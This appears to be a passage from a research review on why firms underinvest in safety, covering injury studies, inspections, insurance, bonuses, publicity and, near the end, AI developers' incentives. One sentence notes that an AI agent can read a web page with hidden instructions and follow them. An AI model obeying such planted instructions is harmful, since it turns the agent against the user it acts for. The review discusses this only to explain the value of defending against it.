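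The threshold in this case is 0.38. If the strength of managers' response exceeds the level at which a threshold first appears by only half as much, the threshold is 0.07, so the firm can survive much deeper cuts.

In one pair of simulations, Rahmandad and colleagues gave the same firm a temporary drop in revenue. The firm recovered when the drop was 25% but collapsed when it was 30%. Its managers followed the same rule both times, and revenue in the two simulations looked similar at first.

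This makes the threshold very hard to learn about. A manager who cuts training in one downturn meets the target and wins praise, then cuts maintenance too in the next. Each success encourages a deeper cut without showing how close the firm is to the threshold. Capability is also hard to measure, and when that capability is safety, its decline may stay hidden until an accident.

Other people may also learn the wrong lesson from firms that cut investment. Rahmandad and colleagues ran their model 1,000 times for each combination of management style and volatility in demand. When demand was volatile and managers cut investment strongly to protect revenue, most firms failed. The survivors had steady revenue, and many had been lucky with demand. Anyone who studied only the survivors would see little harm in cutting investment. This might explain part of the favourable evidence in accounting research,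 but the simulations can't establish that it does.

Nobody has found such a threshold in a real firm, and the managers in the model never change their rule, however bad the results. Chance alone could also explain why disasters happen only occasionally, since even the underspending firm in the earlier example would more often than not go ten years without an accident.

The two explanations differ on what should happen before a disaster. If a firm has crossed a threshold, overdue maintenance and small failures should increase faster and faster, and a board that tracks them will have some warning. If the firm has instead spent too little at a constant rate, those figures could look the same in the year of the disaster as in the ten years before it. The board would then need an estimate of the risk itself to see that anything was wrong.

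## Do firms cut safety when money or targets press?

If managers learn to cut prevention because the harm comes late, firms should cut it most when they need cash or earnings soon. Researchers can test this with firms' records, but only indirectly. Companies do not generally track what they spend on safety, as Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) point out in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, so researchers mostly count injuries instead. Researchers also cannot put firms under financial pressure at random. A badly run firm may be short of money and have many accidents without either causing the other, so a study's reliability depends on how well it deals with that possibility.

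### What executives say they would cut

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. In the survey, 80% said they would reduce discretionary spending on research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. The question grouped all three, so it is unclear how many would cut maintenance in particular, but interviewees did mention postponing maintenance. One executive said such methods appeal because auditors can question an accounting choice but cannot readily challenge a business decision.

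In another question, a firm whose capital costs 12% can invest in an equally risky project that returns 16%. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's figure by 10 cents. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the firm would otherwise earn $2.00, but at 59% if it would otherwise earn $1.90 and the project would make it miss the forecast. The project was equally good in both cases, so the forecast must account for the difference.

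The executives were even less willing, at about 52%, when the firm was going to miss the forecast by 50 cents anyway. The firm could not have reached $1.90 in that case, so they were probably also reluctant to make bad earnings look worse.

The surveyed executives had some reason to worry about missing earnings forecasts. When eBay fell one cent short of forecasts for the last quarter of 2004, its share price dropped 22%, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Many of the executives thought a small sacrifice of long-term value was less bad than such a drop. But only about 10% of those approached replied to the survey, and people do not always act as they say they would.

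### Injuries at firms that just meet forecasts

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They found that firms that met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts had an injury rate about 12% higher than other firms. The trade publication OHS Insider reports this as one worker in 24 injured at those firms, against one in 27 at the others.

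This evidence is more convincing than a simple link between injuries and profits because the comparison group includes both firms that missed their forecasts and firms that beat them comfortably. If bad management caused both the injuries and the weak earnings, the firms that missed should have had the most injuries, but the rate was highest among firms that just met their forecasts. After allowing for other differences, the rate was still 5 to 15% higher in periods when a firm just met its forecast than in other periods.

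Among firms that just met forecasts, injuries were more common where output per employee had risen and where the firm had cut discretionary spending. A rush of orders could explain the first pattern even if no one was trying to reach a target, because people who work longer and faster get hurt more often, but it would not explain the spending cuts.

The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Caskey and Ozel suggest that these conditions make injuries more salient, so managers have them in mind when they decide. But higher compensation and lost contracts also make injuries more expensive, and a manager who had weighed the costs correctly all along would respond to that too. We therefore can't tell from this pattern whether managers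 overlook injuries or knowingly accept them.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, especially where internal oversight is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts are present. A firm may benefit from attention from investors and still cut corners when it is close to a target.

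### When cash runs short

Cohn and Wardlaw studied a different kind of pressure, a shortage of money to invest. They linked injury records from more than 25,000 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 to the finances of the companies that owned them. A rise of 22 percentage points (one standard deviation) in a company's debt as a share of its assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day.

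These estimates compare each workplace with itself in other years, so permanent differences between safe and dangerous workplaces cannot explain them. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which is evidence against accidents driving firms into debt. A manager who lets both the finances and the machines deteriorate could still create the same pattern. When Cohn and Wardlaw made the same comparison for cash instead of debt, they found no relationship.

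They therefore studied three events that changed how much cash some firms had, for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they compared workplaces whose owners gained or lost cash with similar workplaces whose owners did not.

| Event | Whose cash changed | Change in injuries for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, 2004 | Firms with foreign profits gained | 8.7% fewer | Such firms may differ in ways nobody measured |
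| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Firms with a lot of debt falling due lost | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Oil producers gained when prices rose (the study counted injuries only at their other businesses) | 8.4% fewer | Only 19 oil-producing firms |

No single result would be persuasive alone, but the three events affected largely different sets of firms, so hidden differences are unlikely to have pushed all three results in the same direction. The actual effects were smaller than those in the table because the events changed cash flow by much less than a standard deviation. Injuries at the affected workplaces fell by about 2.4% of the average rate after the tax holiday and rose by about 2.8% in the crisis.

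Injuries also appear to be expensive for the firm. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that one extra injury costs it about $99,000, and that a one-standard-deviation rise in the injury rate lowers its market value by an amount equal to 6.1% of the assets on its books. That is a smaller percentage of market value for any firm worth more than those assets. Cohn and Wardlaw advise caution about these figures, since poor management could both raise injuries and lower a firm's value.

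If the figures are roughly right, cutting safety works like an expensive loan. A firm that saves $1 million by putting off repairs and training, then pays $1.5 million in extra costs two years later, is in effect borrowing at 22% a year. If it can get a bank loan at 8%, it should take the loan and do the repairs. A firm that may fail without the money and can't borrow from a bank could reasonably choose the cut, although its workers would bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. If it borrows this way every year, it may end up in the capability trap.

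Lenders sometimes add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety gets worse after a firm breaks the terms of a loan, which gives its creditors more say in how it is run. Filer and Golbe had earlier found instead that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the earlier study was small, did not compare each firm with itself over time, and counted violations instead of injuries, even though a firm can make its workplaces more dangerous without breaking a rule.

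### Buyouts and nuclear plants

In a private-equity buyout, an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and hopes to sell it at a profit some years later. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell after buyouts of publicly traded American companies between 1997 and 2007, even though debt seems to push injuries up. They compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. Over the four years after a buyout, annual injuries per hundred employees fell by 0.74 to 1.00 relative to the comparison workplaces, or 11 to 15% of the earlier rate. That is three or four fewer injuries a year at an average workplace of 448 people.

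After the buyouts, government inspectors who arrived unannounced also became 22 to 29% less likely to find a serious violation, which suggests that the fall in injuries was not just underreporting. The new owners cut jobs mainly at the safer workplaces, so the elimination of dangerous jobs does not explain the fall either. Injury trends at the bought-out and comparison workplaces had looked alike before the buyouts. However, the comparison cannot rule out that investment firms picked companies whose operations were about to improve or were easy to improve. In a smaller sample of companies that were already privately owned, buyouts made no detectable difference.

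Debt still seems to have mattered, since injuries fell less after buyouts that relied on more of it, but something else must have outweighed its effect. Executives described much closer monitoring of daily operations after a buyout. One who had worked for a buyout firm said it sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years while it invested, a freedom that public companies lack. Injuries also fell more at companies that many analysts had followed, which makes sense if leaving the stock market relieved them of pressure. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that analysts make firms safer.

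In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of America's nuclear plants passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the plants that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. The comparison is reasonable because whether a plant was sold depended largely on its state's electricity laws, and the two groups had similar safety records before the sales.

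In an earlier version of the study, part of the dissertation *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), Hausman estimated that the sales reduced unplanned shutdowns and power changes by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the data are consistent with a 6% increase in shutdowns and power changes. The plants produced more electricity after the sales, which gave them more hours in which something could go wrong. Per unit of electricity generated, the estimated reductions were 28%, 54% and 42%.

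Lei and Tsai challenged the first of these results in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019). After correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a short *Comment* (2019) in the same journal. The evidence that safety improved is therefore fairly weak, but neither side found the decline in safety that the critics had predicted.

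### When safety pays soon enough

The nuclear plants had an obvious reason to avoid trouble. Running a reactor that already exists is cheap, at about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in figures Hausman cites, compared with about 4.1 cents for plants that burn fossil fuel. If the fossil-fuel plants set the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses this much profit for each day it stands idle:

24 million kilowatt-hours × ($0.0405 − $0.0217) ≈ $450,000

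A regulated utility could pass much of that loss on to its customers, but the new owners had to bear it themselves. Maintenance that prevents a shutdown often makes the reactor safer too, so wanting to make money and wanting to avoid accidents led to some of the same work.

The buyouts may have worked in a similar way. A rule against starting a faulty machine before it is repaired protects the operator from injury and the machine from worse damage. Companies whose injuries fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a buyout firm to sell. Good management could explain both the drop in injuries and the return to the market, but at least the owners did not have to choose between safety and a good price.

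A long-run payoff is not enough to make firms invest in safety. The firms Cohn and Wardlaw studied also seem to have lost value when injuries rose, yet their injuries rose when they ran short of cash. Timing may explain the difference. A reactor's owner loses money on the first day of a shutdown, and a buyout firm can wait a few years for its return, but a company with debts due this year may need the cash before safety spending pays off. No study has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, pressure for profit should help prevention where a failure quickly stops production, and harm it where the damage comes late or falls on outsiders.

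Hausman's caveats fit this reading. The incentive depends on a strict regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and it may disappear at a plant about to close, which has few future profits to protect. The incentive to prevent a catastrophe is also too weak, because the law caps the owner's liability.

Giving employees a share in the company might give them more of the financial benefit of safety. A research brief from Rutgers (2024) reports that workplaces with employee stock ownership plans have lower injury rates, by about as much as other studies attribute to unions. The brief notes, however, that safer firms may be more likely to adopt such plans. The effect of stock options, the subject of *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, is harder to predict. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed today, so it pays off if the share price rises and is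 worth nothing if the price falls, however far. An employee with options therefore gains if fewer accidents make the company more valuable, but is partly protected if a gamble on higher output goes wrong.

### The explosion at Texas City

All of these studies count events that happen fairly often, and most of the injuries in them come from everyday hazards, chiefly falls, overexertion and contact with objects. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample has 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year. Suppose that budget cuts at such a plant double the annual chance of an explosion from 2% to 4%. In 96 years out of 100 there will still be no explosion, and if the cuts do not affect everyday hazards, the plant will still record about 15 injuries. A manager who relies on the injury rate will not see that the risk of an explosion has doubled.

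Most evidence about disasters comes from investigations of single accidents. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, traced part of the cause to the budget. According to Cohn and colleagues' summary of its findings, managers were under intense pressure to cut costs, and in each of the two years before the explosion they removed the replacement of a pressure valve from the draft budget. The investigators concluded that the valve's failure contributed to the accident. Cohn and Wardlaw write that the valve was worn and that not replacing it was an explicit decision.

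The valve was in the draft budget twice, so somebody at the refinery had identified the work and asked for the money. Texas City is therefore closer to the choice between motors and relief valves, where the manager has a specific proposal and a more pressing use for the money. It is a poor example of managers not knowing what prevention they need.

Cohn and Wardlaw can use injury statistics to show that injuries rise when cash is short, but not to identify a repair that a particular firm failed to make. The Texas City investigators could trace one decision from the budget to the equipment that failed.

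### What a disaster cannot show

Texas City is famous because it exploded, and this limits what we can infer from it about budget cuts in general. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 refineries have recently postponed replacing safety equipment. If postponing makes no difference and every refinery has a 1% chance of exploding, ten will explode, and investigators will find a postponed replacement at six of them. If postponing doubles the risk, sixteen will explode, and investigators will find a postponed replacement at twelve of them.

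A reader will find a postponed replacement in most accident reports whether or not postponement raises the risk of an explosion. To learn whether it does, the reader would have to know how many of the refineries that did not explode had also postponed replacements, and nobody writes reports about those. Even if postponement doubles the risk, 588 of the 600 refineries that postponed will have no explosion that year.

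The physical evidence from Texas City partly answers this objection, because investigators found that BP had cut its budget before the explosion and that the part it had declined to replace was one of the things that failed. This is good evidence that the cut contributed to this accident, but it doesn't show how often such cuts lead to accidents.

It also doesn't settle whether the managers' decision was unreasonable when they made it. Every large plant leaves some requests out of its budget. Whether this one should have been funded depends on what the valve cost and how likely a failure looked at the time, compared with the other requests. Investigators who know which part failed will find it hard to judge the decision fairly. Dillon and Tinsley's participants similarly judged a project manager by how the project turned out.

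The same caution applies to cases that critics choose to make a point. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project (2022), a campaign group, describes Packers Sanitation, a cleaning company. Since the investment firm Blackstone acquired it in 2018, OSHA has investigated at least four amputations and three deaths among its workers. This is consistent with the finding that injuries fall on average after buyouts, since they can still rise at some companies. Success stories have the opposite bias, so readers would need to know how many similar programmes failed before generalising from the apparently impressive maintenance programme at BP's refinery in Lima.

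A fairer test would start with refineries that had explosions and match each to several others of similar age and design that did not. Engineers who had not been told which refineries had explosions would then read the budgets from the years before each explosion and record what each refinery had postponed. If the refineries that had explosions had postponed far more, that would be evidence that cuts cause disasters, and the size of the gap would suggest how much they raise the risk.

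## What has been shown to make firms invest more in prevention?

Researchers who test remedies for underinvestment also lack figures on safety spending, so they usually measure training, rule violations or injuries. These are imperfect substitutes, because injuries can fall for reasons other than higher spending, and a drop in recorded injuries can reflect changes in recording rather than in safety. But in several of these studies, a lottery or an arbitrary cut-off determined which firms received the remedy, so those studies are better evidence of cause and effect than most of the research on debt and earnings targets.

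### Informing managers and workers

A large experiment in Chile suggests that giving managers better information may achieve little by itself. Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*. They worked with a non-profit insurer that also offers its member firms free safety training. In 2013 the insurer's experts visited 12,761 firms with up to 50 workers and sent each manager a prevention plan of 30 or 40 legalistic pages. The firms had plenty to improve, since only about 19% met the minimum legal requirements.

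The researchers then emailed about 8,000 of the managers, chosen at random. Some emails compared the firm's accident rate with its sector's average, some linked to a two-page summary of the plan with a checklist, and some showed what accidents cost a typical firm in the sector. In a separate random draw, they picked about 5,000 firms to receive a letter and 20 pamphlets for the manager to hand out. The pamphlet called safety "everybody's work", told workers that their manager had a prevention plan, and listed up to three of the firm's main risks.

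The emails alone had no detectable effect on training or accidents, although managers opened only 24% of them. The pamphlets did have an effect. The table gives annual rates.

| | Before | Change over 12 months | Change over 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety courses per 1,000 workers | 3.2 | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| Courses on risks named in the pamphlet, per 1,000 workers | 0.35 | +0.95 | +0.79 |
| Accidents per 1,000 workers | 48 | −6 | −8 |
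| Workdays lost per accident | 16.0 | −1.5 | −1.3 |

The results for accidents and for courses on the named risks stay significant after a correction for the number of tests. The overall rise in training is less certain. Firms hiding accidents is an unlikely explanation for the accident result, because they would presumably hide minor ones first, which would raise the average number of days lost per recorded accident.

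At a firm of average size, with 14 workers, the improvement is about one fewer accident every ten years. No manager could have noticed that, so none would have learned from experience that the pamphlets were worth handing out.

The true effect may still be smaller than the estimate. In a follow-up survey, 44% of managers remembered the package, and 84% of those, or 37% of all managers surveyed, said they had handed out the pamphlets. If the pamphlets had no effect at the other firms, the estimate implies that accidents fell by about 40% at the firms that handed them out, which would be an extraordinarily large effect for a pamphlet.

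Brahm and colleagues estimate that extra training accounts for about 3 fewer accidents per 1,000 workers, nearly half of the fall. But even if each extra course taught 20 people, the courses would reach only 36 in every 1,000 workers, and 36 workers would normally have fewer than two accidents a year between them. Training could account for 3 fewer accidents only if the trained workers had unusually dangerous jobs or taught their colleagues.

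### One experiment with several explanations

Earlier papers on the same experiment describe the successful treatment differently.

| Version | Name for the pamphlet treatment | Reported effect of the emails |
|---|---|---|
| Brahm, Lafortune and Tessada (2018), in *Is workplace safety everybody's business?* | Information to workers | The comparison with the sector cut accidents for six months at firms that were worse than average |
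| Brahm, Lafortunez and Tessada (2022), a later paper with the same title | Prevention information to workers | None |
| Brahm, Lafortune and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to Organizational Performance* | Relational contracts (informal understandings that last because both sides value the relationship) | None alone, but the cost and checklist emails strengthened the pamphlets' effect |
| Brahm and colleagues (2026) | Collaboration | None alone, but emails of any kind strengthened the pamphlets' effect |

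Every version that gives a figure reports a fall in accidents of about 15%. They all use the same data, so this isn't replication, but it does show that the main result held across several rounds of analysis. The reason for the fall is much less certain. A single package informed workers, urged teamwork and revealed that the manager had a plan, which may have made the plan harder to ignore, and the experiment cannot separate these effects. They imply different remedies, since a firm could copy the information with a poster but could not create trust that way.

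The claim that the emails strengthened the pamphlets' effect deserves particular caution. In the 2026 version, the whole fall in accidents came from firms chosen by lottery to get both the pamphlets and the emails, where accidents fell by 14 per 1,000 workers. If unopened emails made no difference, all of that fall must have come from the firms of the 24% of managers who opened theirs. Those firms would then have had 58 fewer accidents per 1,000 workers, which is more than the average of 48 before the experiment.

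The 2018 result for the sector comparison also closely matches the Behavioural Insights Team's account of an email to safety managers. That account probably describes the same experiment, so the two should not count as separate evidence that such comparisons work.

A different field experiment, by Boudreau (2024), as summarised by Brahm and colleagues, better supports the collaboration explanation. Enforcing a rule that managers and workers must sit together on safety committees improved compliance and reduced visits to on-site clinics. An exploratory analysis also suggests that the Chilean pamphlets worked only where few workers left each month. This would make sense if people cooperate more when they expect to keep working together.

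### Random inspections

An inspector also brings information, but can fine the firm. Comparing inspected workplaces with others is usually misleading, because inspectors often go where there has just been an accident. But between 1996 and 2006, California's state regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

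In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and injury claim costs by 26%, and that the decline in injuries lasted at least five years. The study used insurance claims instead of firms' own injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. In the late 1980s, after regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

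Inspected firms employed an estimated 2.7% more people than the others (95% interval −0.5% to +5.8%), so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. Their sales were an estimated 0.2% higher, but this estimate is much less precise, with an interval from −8.4% to +8.8%.

These results do not establish that the firms had been neglecting their own interests. Claims at these firms averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26% reduction is worth about $6,600, or 0.3% of payroll. The study did not measure what firms spent to comply, and a cost as large as this saving would be too small to detect in the sales figures. Levine estimates that employers saved a total of $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, but that assumes two to five dollars of indirect costs for every dollar of claims, a ratio taken from a survey of executives.

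A larger federal study, covering 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces in a lottery for inspections, found a smaller effect. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over the next few years (p = 0.07), according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. That comparison understates the effect of an inspection, because about 20% of the selected workplaces were never inspected and 24% of the others were inspected within three years. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection averted 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9%. They add that the regulator could have averted up to twice as many by choosing workplaces better. An inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, so at 2.4 injuries averted per inspection it spent about $1,400 per serious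 injury averted, not counting what firms spent on repairs.

The evidence is less clear on how much of the effect comes from fines. A review of 43 studies, reported by The Safety Mag, found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without them do not. But inspectors fine the workplaces where they find faults, and those workplaces have the most to put right, so the fines may not explain the whole difference. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, another review, concludes that the effect of fines is uncertain and rates the evidence as low or very low quality.

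### Premiums that follow the accident record

Insurers can make accidents more expensive for a firm without inspecting it. Under experience rating, a firm that has had more costly accidents than similar firms pays a higher premium. In Chile, a bad record can raise the premium by as much as 2.4% of payroll. The firms in the pamphlet experiment already faced this incentive, but most still made little use of free training.

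Tompa, Cullen and McLeod's *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (2012) found moderate evidence that experience rating, which ties a firm's insurance premiums to its past claims, is associated with fewer injuries. A broader review of 100 studies, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues' *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), did not find support for economic incentives. California's insurance rating bureau, WCIRB, found that claims became 17% less frequent at employers new to experience rating, relative to similar employers without it.

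Fewer claims do not necessarily mean fewer injuries, since a firm also lowers its premium by persuading injured workers not to claim. In British Columbia, between 4% and 13% of people with work injuries met pressure or inducements from their employer not to claim, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury to be common*. (Many others fail to claim because they don't know they can, or don't think it worth the time.)

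Suppose experience rating raised the share of injuries that employers keep out of the claims data from 4% to 13%. Before the change, 100 injuries would lead to 96 claims. A 17% fall in claims would leave about 80, representing about 92 injuries. Injuries would therefore have fallen by 8%, about half the fall in claims. Insurers can counter this incentive by rewarding prompt reporting, as South Australia has done since 2009 and Tasmania since 2010 in schemes that Lane, Gray and colleagues (2018) studied.

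Experience rating works less well for rare disasters, because even a dangerous plant will usually have a clean record. The insurer would have to inspect safety equipment, such as relief valves, to charge a dangerous plant more than a safe one.

### Bonuses for safety

A higher premium affects the firm but may not affect the manager who sets the maintenance budget. Some companies therefore link executives' pay to safety, usually measured by the injury rate. The Chilean and American experiments did not vary anyone's pay, so they cannot show whether this works. The effect of such a bonus depends heavily on how safety is measured.

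Suppose the plant manager choosing between new motors and relief valves is paid 10% of the costs they save the firm this year. The motors would save $450,000, so the manager would receive $45,000 for choosing them. If the firm also offered a $50,000 bonus for every year without an explosion, the valves would raise the manager's chance of receiving it from 98% to 99%, which is worth $500. The bonus would have to be $4.5 million for the valves to be worth as much to the manager as the motors.

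Because injuries are frequent, a bonus for a low injury rate gives the manager more opportunity to affect the result, but the quickest way to lower the rate may be to discourage workers from reporting injuries. Workforce-wide bonuses carry the same risk, since an injured worker who reports may cost colleagues money. In a survey of 150 employers in British Columbia, 16 said they offered a bonus or incentive for an accident-free workplace, according to the BCFED's *Selected findings from the Institute from Work and Health Claim Suppression study*.

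Even an accurately reported injury rate can fail to reflect the most important danger. In 2010, an explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was owned by the drilling contractor Transocean. The next year, the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its statistical measures, and it paid its executives safety bonuses.

A firm can instead pay managers for preventive work that someone can check, such as testing every relief valve on schedule. Their pay then doesn't reward hiding injuries or depend on whether a rare accident happens. But managers may finish the work on the list and neglect dangers that nobody has listed, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

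### Publicity about violations

Regulators can also publicise the penalties they impose. In 2009 the US safety regulator, OSHA, began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cut-off, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Because OSHA did not announce this rule, workplaces with penalties just above the cut-off should otherwise have been like those just below it. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) therefore compared what happened near the two groups.

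After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. Serious accidents fell too. In an earlier version of the study, Johnson (2017) found that a penalty above the cut-off led to 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or several hospitalisations in the surrounding group of workplaces over three years (a drop of 0.13 inspections, p = 0.041). Routine inspections, which do not depend on accidents, did not change.

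Johnson's best-known estimate is that one press release improves compliance as much as 210 inspections. The estimate in the 2017 version was 40 or more. The published figure includes workplaces up to 31 miles away, and Johnson told Safety+Health (2020) that it required some assumptions. The evidence that publicity helps is stronger than the evidence for how many inspections it can replace.

Johnson considered two reasons why a press release might work. Managers might fear inspection more after reading about a neighbour's fine, or they might fear for their own firm's reputation. Other violations fell at least as much as those the press release described, which suggests that managers were not just learning what inspectors look for. Workplaces named in a press release also seemed to improve more than those that paid almost the same fine without publicity, though that sample was small.

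The strongest clue to why press releases improved compliance is that their effect depended on unions. A press release led to 3.8 fewer violations, except in states whose laws weaken unions, where the effect was close to zero. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly demands from workers, who can use bad publicity in bargaining. This favours reputation as the explanation, but it does not rule out fear of inspection, because workers with a strong union may also be more willing to call in an inspector.

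Injunctive norms, which concern what firms ought to do, could explain part of the effect. The regulator's public condemnation conveys such a norm and could have improved compliance. A descriptive norm should have made compliance worse, because a report that a neighbouring firm broke the rules suggests that breaking them is common. Managers may feel the regulator's disapproval more keenly where organised workers share it. The study did not measure what managers believed, so it cannot distinguish a response to disapproval from a calculation about wages and strikes.

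The effect of praising firms for safety is harder to evaluate than the effect of blaming them. OSHA's voluntary recognition programme reports that its members have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but Levine points out that firms need a below-average rate to join and stay in. If a hundred average firms adopted the programme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have few injuries for a couple of years by chance and qualify.

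### Making danger visible before an accident

Inspections, premiums and publicity mostly respond to something that has already gone wrong. Near-miss reporting is meant to give firms evidence earlier. When workers report a near miss, someone investigates the cause and the firm decides what to fix. The reports can also give managers enough events to judge whether prevention works.

Suppose that dangerous near misses are ten times as common as explosions, and that a safety measure halves both. A plant's annual chance of a near miss then falls from 20% to 10%. The number of yearly observations needed in each group, by the same formula that gave 2,300 for explosions, is

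7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 200

A firm could run that test for five years with 40 plants in each group instead of 460. The test is useful only if near misses and explosions have the same causes, so reports of people tripping on stairs would not help measure the risk of explosions.

Incident reporting works only if people report consistently, and they have reasons not to. A report may expose the reporter's own mistake or stop production. If the number of reports doubles, the plant may have become more dangerous or its workers more honest, so a manager who earns a bonus for a low count can get it by discouraging reports. American aviation handles this by separating reports from punishment. NASA runs a confidential system in which pilots describe their own errors, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

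Someone also has to treat near-miss reports as warnings. A board that sees near misses as successes, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did, could take many such reports as evidence that the plant is safe. The Chilean managers had a list of their firm's dangers, and simplifying it did not by itself reduce accidents. A firm could therefore set a deadline for each repair and show the board which repairs are overdue.

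Boards can also track preventive work directly. Dyreborg and colleagues found that engineering controls, such as machine guards, reduce injuries more than other approaches do, especially when they work without anyone deciding to use them. Training did little unless firms combined it with other safety measures, and the evidence on audits and certification was too limited to judge. Counting the guards fitted to dangerous machines is therefore better supported by this evidence than counting hours of training or certificates.

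## What does an AI developer gain from investing in safety?

Most of the evidence so far comes from factories, refineries and governments. AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced general-purpose AI models, do preventive work too. But much of what they call safety work also improves their products, so a developer can spend heavily on safety and still neglect prevention. The developer's gain depends on who benefits from the work and when.

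### Safety work that sells and safety work that doesn't

| What the work does | Examples | Who gains, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Improves the product | Fewer invented facts, fewer embarrassing outputs | The developer and its customers, within months |
| Lets the developer sell or comply | Audits that customers ask for, insurance, documents that a law requires | The developer, when it signs a contract or avoids a fine |
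| Averts rare or severe incidents | Protecting a model from theft, testing whether it could help someone make a weapon, research on misaligned behaviour (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) | Mostly other people, at an unknown date |

Competition should give developers enough reason to address the first row. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, notes that unreliable answers slow the adoption of AI in areas such as finance, so a developer that stopped its models inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Work on the second row also pays off fairly soon. Large customers, for example, practically require their suppliers to carry liability and cyber insurance. But like the plant manager who buys relief valves, a developer that lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% has nothing to show its customers.

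Some safety work both averts future incidents and benefits the developer now. An AI agent, which acts on a user's behalf, can read a web page containing hidden instructions and follow them. Defending against this averts severe incidents and also helps to sell agents. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) says that doubts about security and reliability are holding back their adoption. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both less harmful and more useful. Tests for dangerous capabilities also bring an immediate benefit once a law or a large customer demands them, although the developer may then do only as much testing as it needs to pass.

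Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular, and cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should get more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many experts wanted more of it, but fewer wanted "much more". This difference fits Trout's argument, but the survey is weak evidence for underinvestment because the experts gave opinions about priorities and did not estimate how much harm another dollar would avert.

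### A market for safer models

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much safety work the market itself will pay for. One AI developer sells access to a model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that use it as a chatbot, which sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms bear the cost of such accidents, and further safety training makes accidents rarer. Everyone then acts in this order:

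1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete for customers.

For each unit that a firm sells, accidents cost it

b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the number of training examples the developer uses and k is the number the firm adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the developer's general training carries over to the firm's business. The other two constants set how costly accidents are (b) and how quickly training reduces them (β). The formula has the same shape as one of Gordon and Loeb's breach functions.

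A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Suppose five firms sell partial substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1). For every dollar one firm gains by lowering its accident costs, the other four lose a total of 57 cents. The firm ignores that loss, but an industry that coordinated its spending would count only the net gain of 43 cents. If β is 1, each firm therefore gives its model about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit.

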